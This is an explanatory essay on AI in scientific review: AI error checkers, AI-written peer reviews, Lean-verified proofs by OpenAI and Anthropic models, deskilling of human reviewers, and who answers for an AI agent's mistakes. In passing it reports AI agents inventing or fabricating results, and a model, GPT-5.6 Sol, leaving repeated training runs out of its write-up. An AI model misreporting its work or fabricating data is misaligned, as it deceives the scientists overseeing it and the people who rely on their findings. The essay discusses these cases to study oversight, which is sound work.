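An AI checker needs a definition of an error, and whoever sets it has already made part of the judgement about whether a result is correct, even though an AI-in-the-loop arrangement is supposed to leave that judgement with people. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built does not assess the choice of experiments, so it could report no errors in a paper with correct algebra and a badly designed experiment.

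The checker also classifies errors by how much they matter. It marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, while the human reviewers marked 86, and only 62 were marked by both. People with time to read only the mistakes the checker marked as substantive would have missed 24 that the reviewers considered substantive. One of these was a false claim about multiplying two matrices, which the checker had marked as minor.

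An AI checker can enforce conventions through false alarms. One paper used an unusual letter for a list of probabilities and defined it precisely, but the checker reported an error, probably because other papers use that letter for something else. Changing a letter does no harm, but if an author drops a sound, unusual method to avoid a warning, the checker has influenced the science without anyone giving it that authority.

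Wang and colleagues distinguish several levels of authority. An AI can give private feedback to authors, help reviewers write their reports, submit an official review, or contribute to scores and decisions. They argue that doing well at one level does not justify moving to the next. Someone has to check whether each of PAT's comments is right, and at STOC the author did this. At AAAI, the AI's review contained no score or recommendation, but it became part of the record that senior committee members could consult.

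Jayaram and colleagues describe a further step, in which AI writes all the reviews and a person reads them and decides whether to accept the paper. That person may know nothing about the paper except what is in the reviews. People would then be verifying the AI's work, even though other people had done the research.

AI may already influence which papers are accepted, even without a formal role in the decision. Wang and colleagues cite a study of ICLR 2024 in which papers with at least one apparently AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. The study inferred the use of AI instead of observing it, so the association is not necessarily an effect of AI.

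In July 2026 the company QED Science published an AI-generated ranking of what it called the top 1 per cent of preprints. Spichak, in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?*, reports that the score combines originality and validity, and that the company called it more accurate and less biased than judging a paper by its journal. QED's cofounder, Oded Rechavi, told Spichak that experts had examined 100 cases where the score and the journal disagreed. They reached a confident view on 70 and agreed with the score in more than 64 per cent of those 70. This is some evidence that the score is a better guide to quality than a journal's name, which is a poor guide.

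A. Sina Booeshaghi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the company had neither shown that the score measures quality nor released its code. Rechavi says the code is proprietary. When Booeshaghi submitted the company's own white paper to the tool, the paper scored 46 out of 100.

A STOC author could check each of PAT's comments against the proof and ignore the wrong ones, but a scientist left out of QED's ranking can't check how the score was calculated. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that when reviewers use AI, conferences should let authors flag comments they believe the AI made up, so that a person has to look at them again.

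## Mathematics, where software can check the proof

An AI checker such as PAT can misjudge a step in a proof written in ordinary prose. Software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so neither a person nor an AI model has to judge whether the steps are valid. Mathematics therefore shows what people still have to judge once software has checked whether an argument is valid.

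Mathematicians were already arguing about computer-assisted proof in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof of this four-colour theorem had well over a thousand cases, too many for a person to check realistically by hand, so they used a computer. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians were accepting the theorem partly on the evidence of a computer experiment. Others complained that a long list of cases did not explain why four colours suffice. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. This answered most of the doubts about correctness, but the formal proof still relied on hundreds of cases, so it explained no more than the original.

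### How Lean works

Lean is the proof checker used for most of the recent AI results. A user gives it definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. The proof can use Mathlib, a shared library of results that Lean has already accepted. To skip a step, the user has to write "sorry" in its place, and Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete.

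Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it or how. An AI can try thousands of bad arguments, because Lean will reject them using only some computer time. Delegating proofs to an AI can therefore save people time even if very few attempts pass.

Lean leaves at least three things to people: whether the formal statement says what they meant, why the result holds, and whether it matters.

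### A provable statement that says the wrong thing

Consider the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, counting 0 as a natural number. There is no such number, because every number is the sum of itself and 0. A mathematician would reject the definition, but Lean accepts a proof of this statement about it:

`sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n} = 0`

The part in braces is the set of natural numbers *n* that no *x* and *y* add up to, and `sInf` picks out the smallest member of a set. This set is empty, but `sInf` has to return something and is defined to return 0 in that case, so the statement is true in Lean. Someone who read it as "the smallest number that is not a sum of two natural numbers is 0" would believe something false, since 0 is 0 + 0.

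*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses this definition to show how an AI can get Lean to accept a meaningless passage. The paper also proves that no program could spot every such definition in advance, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it is little guide to how often translation fails in ordinary papers. The proof depends on specially constructed definitions, and mathematicians have no general method for spotting those either.

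In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues report that Jack McCarthy examined one book in which Meta said it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied on other AIs for most of its checks on whether the translations were faithful.

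A person can trust a theorem without reading its whole formal proof, but somebody has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would take about 90 weeks to read at one line a second for 40 hours a week.

### Two proofs of the same theorem

Lean can also confirm a theorem without confirming the proof that people read. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the theorem, which was true, although the written proof was still wrong.

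Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the paper and the Lean proof that OpenAI published for its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. The solution proves that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. In one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function where the Lean proof needs five. In another, the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. The researchers say that Lean has not verified the paper, though they do not say that the paper is wrong.

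The theorem itself is not in doubt. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse one of its intermediate results, because only the paper's own argument supports those results.

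AI can help find such mismatches. When the researchers pointed ChatGPT to the passage, it identified each of these two in just over three minutes. The researchers still had to confirm both by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

### OpenAI's October proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Three is a small number, but we would expect this pattern if Lean keeps invalid proofs out.

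A second release followed on 26 October. Its main result was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, posed by Christopher Sogge in 1991, which says roughly that waves cannot stay sharply focused for long. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна, reports that the model produced the final proof on 18 October and that Lean accepted a formal version the next day. Lean had therefore confirmed that the conjecture was true before specialists had much chance to find out why.

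OpenAI released both versions of that proof but held back another, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, so people were still judging correctness themselves.

A specialist can have reason to believe a proof is correct before understanding it. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of a certain quantum game at once falls as the number of copies grows, but could not prove that it falls exponentially. An OpenAI model later proved that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof is correct because there is "supposedly a Lean formalization", but expects to need time to digest it. Yuen is probably among the people best placed to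 understand the proof, since it starts where the 2016 paper stopped.

Many of these findings were verified on the day of release but not yet understood, in Heidari and Mohseni's terms. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

### An AI's proof that two people rewrote

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, did much of the other part for a result that an Anthropic model had found. The result concerns two standard problems in computer science. In 3SUM, a program must decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps.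 After decades of small improvements, researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used that assumption as evidence that many other problems were hard too.

An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security relied on a related problem being hard. Over a session of 16 million tokens with no human input, the model switched to that problem and found a faster way to solve it.

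Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of the model's steps with known results, and worked out further consequences. They also used Claude to generate versions with slightly better exponents, but left these out because the versions were much more complicated. Anthropic used a model to check the main results in Lean only after the two had finished writing.

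They can also explain why the algorithm works. It needs only some of the entries in a large matrix product. A method from 1982 computes the whole product by repeatedly splitting it into smaller ones, forming a tree, and the new algorithm skips the branches that don't contribute to the entries it needs. This saves enough work because those entries share many branches. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other algebraic identities and failed. Other researchers can learn from the explanation which properties of an identity to look for next, which they couldn't learn from a list of valid steps.

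Their algorithm solves 3SUM in about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps. For a million numbers, that is only about 1 per cent fewer than *n*², and the formula leaves out an enormous constant factor, so the algorithm may have no practical use. Lean can confirm the exponent, but the result matters because the field had built on the assumption that the exponent could not go below 2.

Even experts could disagree about what the result means. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call it "a great success for fine-grained complexity", the field that studies such exponents. Researchers had linked problems to one another to show that they were hard, and because of those links, the speed-up for one problem now applies to many others. A sceptic could answer that the field has lost much of its evidence that problems are hard. For example, nobody has a faster way to decide whether three of *n* points lie on a line,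 but the main reason for thinking that none exists has gone.

Checking the formal statement takes judgement here too. A theorem about running time depends on what counts as one step. If the Lean definition counted multiplying numbers of any length as one step, it could be easy to prove that a fast algorithm exists, but the result would mean nothing for real machines. The paper uses a standard model that limits the length of the numbers, and a reader has to confirm that the Lean version does the same.

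| | OpenAI's October proofs | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Question | People had posed the problems | A person set a task and the AI changed it |
| Valid proof | Lean, where there is a Lean version | The authors, then Lean for the main results |
| Why it holds | Largely left to readers | The authors |
| What it means | Largely left to readers | The authors, and others may disagree |

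*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP (2026)* appeared within the same month. Unless an AI simplified the proof, other people already understood the argument well enough to rework it.

### New rules for papers and jobs

A correct proof of a hard theorem used to be good evidence that its authors understood it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of the STOC theoretical computer science conference says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference, whose authors had tried PAT a year earlier, allows each author at most five submissions, makes them public under the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

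The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 at each of the two previous editions. A limit of five papers per person does little to curb this growth if most people submit only one or two. The video is a more relevant test, but an author could memorise an AI's explanation, and live questions would be harder to prepare for.

Lance Fortnow, in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), reports similar advice on hiring from a group of theory faculty. They urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This would make it pointless to produce papers in bulk and give committees time to ask proper questions about the few they read.

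Mathematicians had begun to respond before the largest results arrived. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, says that proofs provide both certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. It warns that formal proofs can mislead when concepts are translated between their human and computer versions, which is where Meta's textbooks went wrong. It also says that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof, and it asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI. Sixteen researchers drafted the declaration over eight months, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* (2026).

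In September more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a stronger complaint in an open letter, warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI then helped to set up an independent advisory group, which urged AI companies to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them. Disclosure helps others to judge how a company got a result, but people still have to work to understand it.

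### Why other sciences have no such checker

Lean can verify a theorem because the theorem's truth depends only on axioms and definitions, all of which the software can read. The claim that the A-Lab made a new compound, however, depends on what is in the powder and what other chemists have made before. Software can recalculate a study's statistics, and Lean can verify the theorem behind a statistical test, but neither can establish that an instrument worked or that survey respondents told the truth.

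The same limit applies to mathematics used in physics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is about a set of equations, and only experiments can show how closely a real fluid follows them. Conversely, many physicists take little interest in whether Yang–Mills theory has a rigorous mathematical foundation, because its predictions already match their data.

Mathematicians who use Lean still have to judge whether a formal statement matches what they meant, but they can often do so by reading a few definitions. An economist has to make the same kind of judgement about every variable, sample and model. The regression in HLER's gender-gap paper did not, by itself, measure the gap, and software could have confirmed every calculation without detecting this.

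## Skills and accountability when people mainly review

Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted by Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing the experiments and analyses their AI agents ran overnight. Most experiments on how well people check work test them on a single occasion, so they can't show how well the same people would check after five years of mainly reviewing, or how well their students would.

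### The practice that automation removes

In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how, when a machine takes over a process, its operators mostly watch it and step in when it fails. Failures are rare but serious, and operators have to deal with them using skills they no longer practise. As da Silva and colleagues summarise her argument, a system designed to remove people from a task can make their part in it more critical.

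Reviewers get less practice at catching errors as an AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer who checks 500 results a year will encounter 50 errors if the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but only five if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Those five may also be harder to spot if the AI has stopped making obvious mistakes.

In 2023 Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with automated systems, extended the argument to AI. She argued that the more capable and adaptive an AI becomes, the harder it is for people to understand its behaviour, limits and biases. They still have to notice when it goes wrong, so oversight becomes more necessary and more difficult.

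Da Silva and colleagues expect the same in automated laboratories such as the A-Lab. Experienced scientists know from years of manual work how a pipette feels when something is wrong, or when to doubt an instrument. Young scientists who start in an automated laboratory may never learn this, and older ones may forget it. The best evidence for this prediction about laboratories comes from programming, education and medicine.

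### Learning a programming library with AI

Heidari and Mohseni want trainees to work without AI until they are competent. They cite an experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) that gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers used Python every week but had never used Trio. Half of them had a chat assistant, built on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the concepts.

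The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent, a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is only about 15. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

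AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. But it did help people finish the second task. Everyone with AI completed it, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
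|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

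People who asked the assistant for explanations scored about as well as those without AI, or better. The groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may already have been more curious or better programmers.

The lowest scores came from people who repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code. This resembles AI-in-the-loop work, so having people produce the work may not protect their skills if the AI finds and corrects their mistakes. Four people are too few to establish this, but Hosseini's case for AI that checks human research depends partly on people keeping their skills when they work this way.

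The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment shows that people can fail to acquire a skill while using AI, but not whether experts lose skills they already have.

### Answers, hints and explanations

Larger experiments also suggest that the effect on skill depends on what people ask the AI to do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 secondary-school students either an AI mathematics tutor or no AI. The tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent, but its users then did 17 per cent worse than the others in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 per cent and caused no detectable loss in the exam.

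Some studies found that AI left people more capable on their own. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 students access to an AI assistant, which raised their scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it came mainly from students who had asked for explanations. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 adults practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. With the AI as checker, people learned a great deal, perhaps because they had to make the next attempt themselves.

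Studies that found harm fit the same explanation. Fan describes trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also links weaker skills to AI help that replaced people's own reasoning.

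Fan considers this explanation strong but unproven. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different tools, but never controlled how much of the thinking people did while using them. Companies' records of AI use cover millions of conversations and show what people asked for, but not whether they could now do the task alone. None of the studies in Fan's review follows scientists whose work has shifted from doing research to reviewing it.

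### Doctors with the AI switched off

Studies of colonoscopy come closer, because they follow professionals over months or years. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and an AI marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the figure was 22.4 per cent afterwards. If loss of skill caused the whole difference, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

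The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods, so Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but neither they nor the more experienced doctors were significantly better or worse after the researchers removed it.

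A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found a benefit. It compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. All six then worked without AI, and the researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed.

| Detection rate without AI | Without earlier AI use | After AI use |
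|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Orzeszko and colleagues, different doctors in each group | 30.3% | 35.5% |

The Norwegian result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals include a fall of roughly five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the six-point fall in the earlier study. Doctors also used AI for a fairly short period, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies each, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer after that period. The training study has a more basic weakness, which is that it covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and the three who trained with AI may have been better to begin with.

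Nobody yet knows whether routine use of AI makes doctors worse at finding growths. Even if it does, patients might be better off as long as the AI stays on. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A scientist who reviews an AI's research can't rely on the AI to make up for lost skill, because the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

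Suppose an AI agent invents a result, a scientist publishes it without noticing, and a doctor relies on it. The scientist did not invent the result, the company that built the agent did not choose the study, and the agent cannot be held to account. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes Hosseini, Murad and Resnik's concern that heavy reliance on AI could create this kind of "responsibility gap", where no human is clearly responsible. They suggest strict limits on automating some decisions, such as which research to fund or publish.

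Resnik and colleagues argue that scientists should be held responsible for what their AI agents do. They compare an agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but cannot act on moral principles, so the parent, who had a duty to supervise, is responsible. In the same way, they say, scientists must oversee their agents, disclose what the agents did, and remain accountable after publication. That means answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting the paper if necessary, and responding to any allegation of misconduct.

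If an AI agent fabricates data, the scientist would therefore have to answer for it. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that this is harsher than the usual treatment of a senior scientist whose student cheats. They argue that otherwise nobody would be responsible, since the AI agent, unlike a student, is not a moral agent.

American federal rules could support this position, because they allow an institution to find someone guilty of research misconduct for acting recklessly, even without intent to deceive. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output. But they say that charging someone over an agent's misconduct would be unprecedented, and they want guidance on how recklessness differs from negligence. A scientist who reads an agent's paper carefully but never opens its logs might be neither reckless nor negligent, and could still publish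 invented data.

According to Resnik and colleagues, most journals and publishers refuse to list an AI as an author, mainly because it can't take responsibility. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) also leave responsibility with people. Humboldt University of Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines* describes a stronger emphasis on researchers' responsibility for AI output. Researchers should verify the AI's cited sources, factual claims and summaries. The third edition of the guidelines came out in May, and Heidari and Mohseni cite a fourth from October.

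This advice is good for someone who has asked an AI to summarise five papers, but less helpful with an agent that has run hundreds of experiments. Verifying sources would not have exposed the repeated training runs that GPT-5.6 Sol left out of its write-up for Epoch AI. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that, before the research starts, funders ask for a plan that states which stages will use AI and how the team will keep its understanding of the work.

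### A guarantor who cannot check

Hosseini, Murad and Resnik's proposed AI guarantor, or a similar "AI validator expert", would make it clear whom to ask about an AI-assisted study, but that person might not be able to give a useful answer.

If an agent analyses a trial with a statistical method the guarantor has never learned, and the result is wrong, the university can discipline the guarantor, and the guarantor can help to retract the paper. But the guarantor can't explain why the team trusted the result or say which of the team's other papers might contain the same mistake, and people who relied on the paper need those answers more than they need someone to blame.

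Blame can still help if it makes people refuse to sign for work they can't judge, or look for someone who can. But it does little to improve the judgement of those who sign anyway, just as the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no meaningful difference to how well people checked.

The parent in the gift shop could have held the child's hand, but a junior scientist who has to approve an agent's work by Friday, without its logs or the power to delay publication, has no comparable control. If that scientist misses an error, it is fair to place much of the responsibility on whoever set up the job that way. A guarantor needs the authority to stop a paper, access to the records, knowledge of the methods and enough time.

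Time may be the hardest of these to provide. If auditing one AI-run study takes 50 hours, a guarantor who works 1,600 hours a year can audit 32. HLER could write 32 economics papers in less than 14 hours, at 25 minutes each. A laboratory that wants its guarantor's approval to be meaningful may have to produce far fewer papers than its AI could write, or have the guarantor audit a random sample and disclose this.

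A full-time guarantor would also face the problem Bainbridge described, because someone who only reviews research gets no practice doing it. Laboratories could rotate the job among scientists who still run their own studies. They could also plant errors in some papers, which would give reviewers practice and show how many errors they catch.

Heidari and Mohseni propose similar tests for doctoral students, who would perform analyses live and criticise unfamiliar work. Supervision matters in such tests. In two early pilots for the Trio experiment, a quarter to a third of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, some despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by moving to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

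*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers some evidence that supervised tests can distinguish people who learned with AI from people who let it do the work. The study followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to supervised contests that ban AI. The patterns suggest that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute for practice. But the study infers AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt, which could also mean that someone had become a better programmer.

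### What scientists want to keep

Scientists are using AI more and worrying more about its mistakes. Da Silva and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which 62 per cent of researchers used AI, up from 45 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, the share who worried about AI making things up rose from 51 to 64 per cent. In a 2025 survey of 3,000 researchers by Elsevier, another publisher, 58 per cent used AI in their research but only 27 per cent felt adequately trained.

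Da Silva and colleagues interpret the Wiley figures as a sign that people trust AI less as they gain experience with it. The figures don't establish this, because they don't show whether the worried researchers are the experienced ones. New users, or people who avoid AI, could account for much of the increase in worry.

In November 2026 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on conversations with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Many would gladly have agents process large datasets, write code, document procedures and do administrative work. This would free them for fieldwork, mentoring and developing new ideas, which they want to keep doing.

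They also wanted to be able to check more than the final answer. Several compared AI answers with the original publications because a confident summary can contain subtle errors. Some worried that an AI would find only the studies that supported a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 grouped the conditions for trusting an agent under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency, and concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on.

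One interviewee, an early-career biologist, was deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to teach future students. Another questioned whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing in producing it. Both were concerned with what Heidari and Mohseni call durable human understanding. Overall, the interviewees were divided between excitement about AI and deep concern about the future of human scientists.

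Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of these views is. Ai2 builds AI tools for science and recruited participants through a network from its earlier surveys, so the sample may leave out people with little interest in such tools. Some scientists may also want to keep manual skills that no longer matter, or happily give up skills they still need to catch an AI's errors.

Surveys and interviews also cannot show whether scientists' skills are declining, or whether people check AI output as carefully as they say. People have some sense of what they have learned. In the Trio experiment, people who worked without AI reported learning more and scored higher on a quiz. But a scientist who has gradually stopped noticing a certain kind of error cannot easily tell. A laboratory could find out by having its reviewers repeat an old analysis without AI once a year and comparing the results.
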